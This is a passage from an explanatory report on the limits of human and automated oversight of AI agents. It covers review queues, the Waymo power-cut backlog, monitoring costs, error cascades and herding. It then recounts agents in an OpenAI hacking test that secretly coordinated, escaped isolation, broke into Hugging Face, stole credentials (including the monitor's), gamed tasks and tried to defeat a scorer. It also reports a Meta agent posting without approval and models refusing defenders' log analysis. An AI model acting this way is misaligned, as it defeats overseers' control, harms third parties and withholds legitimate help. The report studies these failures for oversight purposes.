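| 11 | 55 | 92% | 12 minutes |
| 12 | 60 | 100% | No stable limit |

Adding an eleventh agent increases the reviewer's work by a tenth but doubles the wait for a review. With a twelfth, the reviewer can just keep up on average, but the queue tends to keep growing. This happens because requests arrive unevenly. If none come for five minutes, the reviewer sits idle and can't save those minutes for the next rush.

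The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, that the queue has had time to settle, and that the reviewer handles requests in order, without taking breaks or hurrying. Real reviewers can shorten any queue by approving requests without reading them, and their attention declines over a long session.

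A second reviewer would reduce the mean time for 12 agents to about 1 minute and 20 seconds. Each reviewer would then be idle half the time, so a manager who looks at average workloads may well think one is enough.

The averages are most misleading when all the agents ask for help at once. Suppose ten agents use the same accounting program, its password expires, and each agent sends six extra requests within a few minutes. A reviewer who handles 60 requests an hour could clear the extra ones in an hour if nothing else came in. But 50 ordinary requests still arrive every hour, so the queue shrinks by only ten an hour and takes about six hours to clear. Despite that delay, if one reviewer is always on duty, the day's workload rises only from 83% of capacity to just under 88%.

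### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut off power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo has programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also request confirmation from remote staff that its choice is safe. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the requests came in a "concentrated spike" and formed a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the traffic jams.

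Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, an account by San Francisco's transportation authority of a hearing in March, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes. These figures can both be right, since the first counts crossings and the second counts cars. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

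Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so nobody outside the company can calculate how overloaded they were. In a hypothetical case where 1,500 cars each send one request within a few minutes and 50 people each answer one a minute, the last car waits half an hour. The same 50 people might be more than enough on an ordinary Saturday.

The wait also made the problem grow, which the simple queue model leaves out. A car stopped in a junction blocks the cars behind it, and those may need help too. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing a street could mean moving particular cars first. Remote staff who treat each car as a separate case may find this difficult, and answering requests in the order they arrive could be the wrong policy.

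SFCTA reports that the surge in the cars' requests for help also delayed Waymo's answers on the hotline for police and fire crews, which held up the people trying to get the cars out of the way. City officials complained that one response took almost an hour.

Waymo eventually suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in stages. It then began sending its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Waymo also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have more capacity to respond.

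Reducing the number of requests makes sense if remote staff almost always answered "go", though Waymo has not published how often they did. But nobody will check the few crossings where the car is wrong. Remote staff also make mistakes. A few weeks later, the remote assistant in Austin gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus.

A fix for power cuts may not help in other emergencies. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require some proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. That seems reasonable, because an earthquake could put many cars in trouble at once and cut their connection to the remote staff.

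### What it costs to watch agents

Few companies have published what it costs to log and review agents at scale. In an opinion article, *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that no mature systems for doing this exist yet. They imagine a bank whose agents sign up new clients. If the bank logged every call to a model, every reasoning step and every exchange between agents, storing and processing the records would become impractical. The bank also couldn't get all the data, because other companies hold some of it.

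Automatic checks cost money too. Srikumar and Nguyen cite figures from Anthropic for classifiers, which are models that look for forbidden content in another model's output. The classifiers at first added 23% to the computing cost of running the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a full check only on what the light one flagged. If, for example, the light check adds 0.5% and flags one output in fifty, the total is 0.5% + 23%/50, or about 1%. However, the full check never examines anything that the light one misses. The figures also concern a model's outputs, and judging a long series of an agent's actions, each of which may look harmless, could cost much more.

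People still have to review what the automatic checks flag. Suppose 1,000 agents take 100 actions an hour each, and a monitor wrongly flags one action in a thousand. That makes 100 false alarms an hour. If each takes a minute to review, two reviewers would spend 83% of their time on them. If one action in a million is harmful and the monitor catches them all, the reviewers will see one real case every ten hours, among 1,000 false alarms. Many cases would take more than a minute. At the bank, a reviewer might need expertise to decide whether an agent had made a defensible judgement or discriminated against a client. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones.

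They recommend that companies monitor high-stakes agents heavily and others lightly. In computer security, companies already save money by recording only a sample of network traffic, such as one packet in a thousand. Sampling is good for measuring the volume of traffic, but a log of one action in a thousand would almost certainly miss a single catastrophic deletion. The tool-hire company would do better to log every deletion and leave out most of the agent's reasoning.

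Some people would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen accept that restrictions matter, but argue that they can only prevent failures a company has predicted. Their own proposal has a similar problem, since a company also has to predict which agents are high-stakes.

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which first reported the incident from internal documents. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an employee followed the agent's incorrect advice, and that for almost two hours Meta employees could access company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

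Srikumar and Nguyen describe this as an agent that exposed data for two hours before anyone caught it. But a Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the agent only answered a question, and that the engineer who acted on the answer could have prevented the exposure by making other checks. Meta has an interest in this explanation, but the reported sequence of events supports part of it, because a person carried out the step that opened the data. A company that monitors agents according to risk would probably have rated one that answers technical questions as low-risk.

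None of these accounts breaks the two hours down into time spent detecting, deciding and acting, so it is unclear whether a better alarm or a faster decision would have helped more. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. If an employee had copied the data in the first minute, closing the access an hour earlier would not have recovered it.

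## How errors spread between agents

Other agents may already be acting on an error while people are still looking for it. Suppose the tool-hire company receives a scanned letter from a manufacturer recalling a generator that overheats. The scan is blurred, so the model number could be G40 or G46. The company owns thirty G40s and no G46s.

1. The agent that reads the post notes that the recall "probably" concerns the G40.
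2. Its one-line summary for the stock agent leaves out the "probably".
3. The stock agent doesn't open the letter. It treats the summary as fact and marks all thirty generators "withdrawn: recall".
4. The bookings agent cancels next week's hires, and the payments agent refunds the deposits.
5. A customer asks whether the recall is genuine. The first agent searches the company's records, finds thirty generators withdrawn because of a recall, and replies that it is.

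The thirty entries look like strong confirmation, but they all come from one guess about a blurred digit.

A human colleague would probably have questioned the recall at the third step. A warehouse worker who has to move thirty generators has a reason to ask for the letter first, and may have serviced one of them last week and found nothing wrong. At the fourth step, a clerk who has to phone a dozen angry builders also has a reason to ask. Neither needs any expertise to ask. People question instructions like these partly because acting on a mistake takes effort, whereas an agent can update thirty records as easily as one.

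*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar invented example from a factory. A forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K", and a purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units. The planning agent receives the forecast and news that the materials are coming, and reorganises the whole factory. Because the order was based on the forecast, it only appears to be a second source. Reid and colleagues argue that a person would have caught the misreading immediately, while an agent typically accepts what another agent sends it.

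An error can also arise when every agent's statement is true. In another of their examples, an agent that manages a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. The surge in demand causes a second, worse blackout.

Agents have also lost uncertainty this way in experiments. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that ended with a confident probability even though the later agents had not verified that the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. Qi, Ma and colleagues point out in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, that the longer such a chain runs, the harder it is to find where the error began.

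### Ten steps and a checker

Errors compound along a chain of agents as they do over one agent's long run of actions. If each of ten steps has an independent 5% chance of going wrong, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If a checker catches 80% of the errors at each step and gets them corrected, only 1% of steps leave an error behind, and the job succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

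This gain depends on the checker noticing what the worker missed. If both run on the same model, a blurred 6 may look like a 0 to both of them. Let *c* be the share of errors that come from blind spots they have in common, and suppose the checker catches none of these and 80% of the rest. The chance that a step leaves an error behind is then

0.05 × (1 − 0.8 × (1 − *c*)).

| Errors from shared blind spots (*c*) | Errors the checker catches | Ten steps succeed with one checker | Ten steps succeed with two such checkers |
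|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 25% | 60% | 82% | 87% |
| 50% | 40% | 74% | 77% |
| 75% | 20% | 66% | 68% |
| 100% | 0% | 60% | 60% |

The last column assumes that the second checker has the same blind spots as the first but otherwise works independently. If half the errors come from shared blind spots, the second checker raises the success rate by only three percentage points, and adding more checkers could never raise it above 78%.

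These figures are only illustrations, because *c* is hard to measure and Reid and colleagues do not estimate it. They do explain why it may be large. Companies often build all their agents on one model because this is cheaper and easier to maintain, and such agents tend to fail on the same inputs. When they fail together, their agreement looks like reliability. Buying models from different developers helps, but probably less than companies hope, since developers train on overlapping data with similar methods.

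The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If the checker wrongly rejects one in twenty correct steps, it raises about 0.48 false alarms per job, compared with 0.40 real ones.

### How the shape of the network matters

A chain is only one way to connect agents. In a star, a central agent hands out work and collects the results. In a mesh, every agent reads what all the others write. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false statement spreads through such networks, much as epidemiologists model an infection. Their model has these variables:

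- *sᵢ*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the false statement at round *t*. An agent adopts it by asserting it or by relying on it for a conclusion.
- β is the probability that an agent that has adopted the statement passes it on, in one round, to an agent that reads its output.
- δ is the probability that an agent drops the statement in one round, because it forgets it, corrects itself or checks the facts.
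- *S*(*t*) is the average of *sᵢ*(*t*) over all the agents, so it gives the share of agents expected to have adopted the statement.

The probability for agent *i* in the next round is

*sᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ) *sᵢ*(*t*) + (1 − *sᵢ*(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β *sⱼ*(*t*))],

where the product runs over every agent *j* whose output agent *i* reads. The first term covers agents that keep the statement, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one source containing the error has a 37% chance of adopting it in that round. With three such sources the chance is 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, and with five it is 90%. Repetition therefore works like additional evidence, even when all five sources have copied the same mistake.

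While few agents have adopted the error, it tends to grow if βρ > δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the network, which measures how strongly the agents feed back into one another. If six agents all read each other, ρ is 5. In a strictly one-way chain, ρ is 0, so the test predicts no growth, but the error can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues call the test a theoretical heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

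They fitted β and δ to measurements from each kind of network. The chance of passing the error along a single link was 0.92 in the chain-like network, 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. But each agent in the mesh has many links, and 98% of the agents there ended up with the error, compared with 92% in the chain. The fitted δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents hardly ever dropped the error once they had it. The model's curves follow the measurements closely, but two adjustable numbers can match many curves that rise and level off, so the close fit is weaker support for the model than it seems.

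### What happened to a planted error

Xie and colleagues tested how far an error spreads in six frameworks (software packages for building multi-agent systems) by giving the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. When the agents were arranged in a chain, the error passed from one agent to the next. In a star, it reached all the workers once the central agent had adopted it, and in a mesh, it reached nearly every agent within three message steps. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up using the outdated notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work.

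The researchers put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which models normally follow. The test therefore shows how an error spreads after one agent has fully accepted it, but not how often agents accept errors. When the researchers instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final output, except in one setting, where it affected the output in 46.7% of tasks.

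Wording made a large difference. When the same kind of claim came with phrases such as "per company policy", it affected 85 to 100% of tasks in most settings. The exception was CrewAI, a star-shaped framework, where it affected about 32 to 52%. LangGraph, also a star, reached 100%, so how a framework passes messages on can matter as much as its shape. These attacks were deliberate, but the finding is also relevant to honest mistakes, such as the one at the tool-hire company, where the summary made a guess look like an official recall.

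How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted in the central agent reached all the agents. An error planted in a worker reached only 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph, because it could spread further only if the central agent adopted it. If the tool-hire company can check only one agent closely, it should check the central one, which gives the others their work.

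Correcting an error later leaves more to clean up. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, the agents had produced an average of one round of material containing the error. By the sixth step, the average was 3.9 rounds. The researchers take this as a sign that groups of agents become harder to correct, but they measured how much wrong material had piled up, which would grow with time even if the agents accepted every correction immediately.

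### Stopping single claims between agents

The remedy in *From Spark to Fire* is a program that reads each message before the next agent receives it. The program splits the message into single claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that follow from the record and sends any that contradict it back to the agent that wrote them, with the conflicting evidence. Most claims in a new piece of work neither follow from the record nor contradict it. The company can choose to pass these on labeled as unverified, to check only those from influential agents, or to check them all.

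Xie and colleagues tested these three settings against false claims in three frameworks. They compared the settings with agents that reviewed their own messages and with an existing guard program that accepts or rejects whole messages. The costs in the table are averages per usable, error-free result. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Method | Outputs without the error | Outputs usable and without the error | Tokens | Seconds |
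|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Guard rejects whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Label unverified claims | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Check claims from influential agents | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Check all unverified claims | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

Of the three settings, the one that uses the fewest tokens provides most of the benefit. Checking every claim uses 2.7 times as many tokens and keeps the error out of only five more outputs in a hundred. The guard that rejects whole messages also keeps out many errors, but mostly because the agents can no longer finish their work.

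The program also has to be able to block claims. When it could detect errors but not block them, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the error, compared with 2.2% with no protection. Detection without blocking still used a lot of computing.

Some results were weaker than the averages. In LangGraph, the cheapest setting kept the error out of only 58% of outputs when the false claim looked like company policy. The program could also consult a knowledge base that the researchers had built for the test, whereas few companies have a reliable record of everything their agents might get wrong. The tool-hire company, for example, has no list of genuine recalls. But the program would at least have labelled the G40's recall as unverified, which would have restored the missing "probably" before the stock agent withdrew the generators.

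### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

False statements are only one cause of failure in multi-agent systems. Mert Cemri and colleagues classified the causes in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They ran seven frameworks on more than 200 tasks and collected the traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did. Six expert annotators labelled what had gone wrong, and the team compared their labels to revise its categories.

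The team identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. The annotators reached a score of 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If two annotators would agree on half their labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94%. The team then used a language model to label more traces, and the collection has since grown to 1,642 traces, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

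| Group | Some of its failures | At the tool-hire company |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys its task instructions | The stock agent has instructions to read every recall letter but doesn't |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent doesn't ask for clarification, ignores another agent's input or drifts away from the task | The stock agent doesn't ask how certain the model number is |
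| Task verification | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result | The first agent "confirms" the recall from records that its own guess produced |

*The Ineliminable Anchor* suggests that these groups correspond to three places where a company could put checks: the instructions for each agent, the handovers between agents, and the test that decides when the work is finished. It also warns that checking every part can't replace checking the whole, because agents can cause side effects jointly, as when two robots each block one of two exits.

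Incorrect verification may be the most useful warning sign of a failed run. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy to runs of three newer models. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. No other type of failure differed so clearly between failed and successful runs. But half of GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs also contained incorrect verification, so finding it doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

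Such counts depend on the frameworks and tasks that researchers choose and on who labels the traces. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that runs with wrong results often finish without an error message, and that AI judges could disagree about why the same run had failed. The close agreement among Cemri's experts therefore doesn't guarantee that a model would label new traces equally well.

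### A song market without people

Agents can also lead one another astray without exchanging messages. In herding, agents copy the choices of others instead of judging for themselves, so they only need to see what others chose. The best-known demonstration with people is the Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. They put participants in separate online markets that offered the same 48 unfamiliar songs. In eight markets people could see how often others had downloaded each song, and in one they could not. Where people saw the counts, a few early downloads could turn a song into a hit, and the hits differed from market to market.

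Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated the experiment with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, presented to the models only as titles and lyrics. Each participant was a model with an invented age, background and taste in music. It used no tools, so it was much simpler than an office agent. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and recommended any number of the four. The next participant saw the updated counts.

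| Condition | Worlds for each model | Participants in each world | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, without counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles sorted by count, with counts |

This makes 12,960 participants for each model and 168,480 in all. Every world contained only one model.

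The researchers measured how far each influenced world departed from the same model's independent choices. If a song's share of all recommendations is *p*(*i*) in the influenced world and *q*(*i*) in the independent one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

*D* = Σᵢ *p*(*i*) log (*p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*)).

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical. On average, it was about nine times as high for the models as for the people in Music Lab under weak influence, and four times as high under strong influence. These ratios exaggerate the difference in how far the shares shifted, because divergence grows faster than the shift. If two songs would each get half of the recommendations when these are made independently, a 60–40 split has a divergence of 0.02 and an 80–20 split has one of 0.19. The second shift is three times as large as the first, but its divergence is almost ten times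 as high.

The second main measure was unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between two worlds that began identically. If a song gets 10% in one world and 2% in another, the difference is eight percentage points. Under both kinds of influence, unpredictability was more than twice the human level for models without a built-in reasoning stage and modestly above it for reasoning models. Under strong influence, three of the reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell slightly below the human level.

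The first 30 participants had a lasting effect. For all 13 models, when influence was strong, these early choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did. More capable models generally herded less, which suggests that newer ones may do better on a task this simple.

### Why the models corrected themselves less

Human crowds recovered from bad starts more reliably than the models did. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half's song ranking with the independent ranking. For the people in Music Lab, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Under strong influence, for example, the correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.66. For the models, some worlds moved closer and others moved further away, and the average change under strong influence was near zero.

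The likely reason is that the models gave more weight to popularity and less to the songs. A simplified calculation shows why this slows correction. Suppose a song gets the next recommendation with probability

(1 − *w*) × its independent share + *w* × its current share,

where *w* is the weight on popularity. After *n* recommendations, an early lead shrinks roughly in proportion to *n* raised to the power −(1 − *w*). Take a song that is ten percentage points above its independent share after 30 recommendations. By the 720th, the lead has fallen to about two points if *w* is 0.5, but is still about seven if *w* is 0.9. On this account the models might correct themselves eventually, and Hashemi and colleagues accept that the experiment was too short to rule this out.

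The comparison with people is loose. Music Lab's participants listened to real songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded songs instead of recommending them. People who tried many songs added more independent judgement, while the models could assess only four songs each. When the researchers let the models assess up to twelve, herding decreased but did not disappear. Only a new experiment with people and models doing the same task could show how much of the difference comes from the models.

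Choosing a popular song is also not an error. The experiment shows that models abandon the choices they would have made alone, which is harmful only if those choices were better. The tool-hire company could see such harm if several agents chose suppliers from a list sorted by how often other agents had used them. A poor supplier with a few early orders could then stay at the top for a long time.

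### Early agreement and ignored corrections

Agents that debate one another can notice mistakes in a way that a majority vote doesn't allow. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how often they do. Their agents discussed questions from eight collections, covering subjects such as medicine, finance, coding and ethics, over one or more rounds. Of 7,300 discussions, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. The researchers built their list of failures from the 3,211 of these that had more than one round.

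In 94.9% of these discussions, the agents failed to recover from a mistake or take up a correction. In 83.4%, there was a problem with how they reached agreement. One common problem was premature consensus, in which agents settle on an answer before checking the evidence. It often began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers. After premature consensus, agents were 1.6 times as likely to ignore a later correction as agents in comparable discussions.

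These percentages come only from discussions that failed, so they can't show how common such problems are in general. For comparison, Pitre and colleagues also had a model label 500 discussions that ended correctly, without telling it the outcomes.

| Problem | Discussions that ended correctly | Discussions that ended wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Failure to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |
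| Premature consensus | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent misunderstanding of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, but the groups differed in whether the agents recovered from them. Part of this difference follows from the definitions, because a discussion in which nobody corrects a wrong answer will end with a wrong answer. The figures for premature consensus are more informative, since agents can agree too early on an answer that happens to be right.

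Increasing the group from three agents to seven reduced reasoning errors, but the larger groups more often overruled a minority that was right, and the overall failure rate did not fall significantly. Putting one agent in charge of the others did not help either. Teams built on a single model communicated more smoothly but recovered from mistakes less often, as one would expect if their agents missed the same errors. The agents' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right, because it rose during the discussion even when they were wrong.

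### When discussion improves the answer

The same experiments also contain good evidence in favor of discussion. Pitre and colleagues report how often the majority's first answer was right and whether the group later changed it. Adding up their categories gives the share of right answers before and after discussion.

| Questions | Majority right at first | Group right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Finance (FinQA) | 37% | 48% |
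| Linked facts (HotpotQA) | 41% | 61% |
| Linked facts (MuSiQue) | 21% | 36% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 54% | 66% |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 7% | 63% |
| Ethics | 71% | 62% |
| All six | 39% | 56% |

Groups corrected about a third of the initial majority answers that were wrong and abandoned only about a tenth of those that were right. Discussion therefore helped overall, although most wrong majorities stayed wrong. The figures don't separate the effect of arguing from that of having more time and more evidence. The medical score starts so low that most of its gain probably comes from evidence the agents gathered as they worked.

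Access to evidence made the clearest difference. On the two question sets that require linking facts from several documents, letting agents search for information cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. On ethics questions, where there is usually nothing to look up, the groups did worse after discussion than before, and they overruled a correct minority far more often than they listened to one.

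Groups of agents can correct individual errors even without discussion if those errors are independent. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and a program takes the majority's answer, the result is right about 90% of the time, compared with 80% if they always make the same mistakes. The agents need to answer before they see what the others think. Even if the tool-hire company had three agents read the recall letter separately and then compared their answers, they could all make the same mistake because they would be reading the same blurred scan. The company would do better to phone the manufacturer.

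## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. People at OpenAI had noticed parts of the problem weeks earlier and fixed one part less than a week before the break-in.

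The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each task gives the agent a weakness in a program to exploit in order to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. All the agents could download software packages from one internal service, which they misused to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet.

Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers the whole period from May to July, including what the company's staff did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs how the agents behaved, mostly during the week of the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

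### What people saw and what they did

The trouble began in training, when agents worked on tasks they could not complete as OpenAI intended. On 12 May an agent needed a file it could not access, so it left a note asking other agents to upload the file. The next day other agents found such notes and began to write their own. The table combines the two accounts.

| Date | What was visible | Who saw it | What they did |
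|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Notes between agents in training runs | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| About 26 May | An agent using the notes, and forbidden internet access | An internal team at OpenAI | OpenAI reports no action |
| 27 June | An alert about agents probing the research network | On-call staff | Traced it to ExploitGym and the notes, and advised that the run need not stop |
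| 5–6 July | An outage, then signs that agents had taken control of the package service | OpenAI's incident responders | Rebuilt the service and closed the known route |
| 7 July | A repaired service | OpenAI's researchers | Resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents on the internet again, with a new message board | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Intruders in Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | Locked them out on 13 July |
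| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure of the attack | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI's incident responders | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Hugging Face login details among the agents' files | Both companies | Connected the attack to OpenAI's agents |

In May, one team had seen an agent using the notes, and by the end of June the on-call staff had found the message board behind the alert. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand why it mattered when they dealt with the outage in July. They saw that agents had broken into a service, and they repaired it.

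The advice of 27 June probably seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now. Agents in a hacking test have to look for weaknesses, so an alert about probing could have seemed normal. The notes were harder to explain that way, because nobody had asked the agents to work together. OpenAI doesn't give the on-call staff's reasons, but it concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

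Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack. Agents had been leaving notes in other runs since May, and OpenAI's much larger intervention a week later kept them off the internet for only two days. Stopping it would have helped mainly if someone had used the time to find out why the agents were writing to one another.

### How long the correction took

OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July. How late this was depends on when the clock starts.

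| Starting point | Time until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|
| First note between agents, 12 May | 68 days |
| An internal team notices, about 26 May | 54 days |
| First alert, 27 June | 22 days |
| First data taken from Hugging Face's servers, 11 July | 8 days and 13 hours |
| Alert about OpenAI's research systems, 19 July | 5 hours and 34 minutes |

The first three periods include the repair in early July, when OpenAI briefly interrupted the activity. Staff had a warning on 27 June but did not understand what it meant for much of the following three weeks. After the break-in, detection took up nearly all of the correction delay. The alert of 19 July came more than eight days after the break-in. It concerned OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI reports no alert of its own about the attack on Hugging Face.

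Five and a half hours is a quick response for people, but less than three hours after the alert, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage. These included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

The attack on Hugging Face was just as fast. Within 13 hours of running their first command on one of its machines, the agents had administrator control over several groups of machines. They also copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face locked them out about two and a half days after the break-in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, all of which appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or a similar test.

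Hugging Face's defenders needed a model to analyse the records of the attack and work out what had happened, but leading US models refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that the company used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, instead.

The attack had also lost much of its force before the lockout. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended these runs, but they don't know which. The attack's biggest setback may therefore have been unrelated to anyone noticing the attack.

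### Why the July repair failed

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rebuilt the package service, removed the login all the agents shared and blocked the paths they had used. These changes stopped the methods they were designed to stop, and the first three recorded attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed. But at 00:06 on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, through a different weakness that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker had known about. The earliest run in the investigators' records had started only about three hours earlier.

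OpenAI had closed a route but had not changed the conditions that led agents to look for one. The agents still had tasks they couldn't do, plenty of time, and a service they all used. As with Waymo's cars and the school buses, the first repair addressed only one of several causes of the behaviour.

The second reason is flaws in how OpenAI had trained the main model behind the attack. The earlier message board and the route to the internet existed during training, which also rewarded some workarounds. In one case, an agent had to reproduce the behaviour of a hidden program by testing it from outside. Instead, it found a way to read the program, handed in a copy and received full credit.

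OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that helped produce the model. Agents probed surrounding systems more often as training went on. Unauthorised communication stayed about as common, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data an agent should not have passed on, rose sharply. Rebuilding the service erased the old notes but didn't change the model. That would have required retraining it or returning to an earlier version.

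It is uncertain how much the training contributed. The agent that started the main board on 8 July worked out for itself that it could leave messages, and apparently didn't know that other agents had already set up a smaller board that day. It might have done this without the training, but the training may also be why it looked for other agents at all. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the question, which was outside their terms of reference.

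Leftover material partly explains what happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that the attackers had left in the package service and used them to regain administrator control. Such material can't explain the relapse on 8 July, because the rebuild had wiped the old board. Ending an agent's run does not remove what it has left behind, so on 20 July OpenAI's responders had to delete 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

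OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident primarily as a security issue. It now attributes the intrusion to models that turned to unacceptable methods when their tasks were hard. This later explanation calls for changes to the training and the tasks, as well as better security.

### How 1,200 agents organised themselves

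OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym after the repair, and about 1,200 of them found the message board. By the end of 13 July, those 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had built to be persistent and never meant to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

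Most of these agents had a task they couldn't solve. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the weakness the task names. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. This may be partly because agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

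Within hours, the agents had worked out what their flags were without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these and finished, but they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag they had not captured in the intended way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI's scorer did not perform, as Wijk and colleagues understand it.

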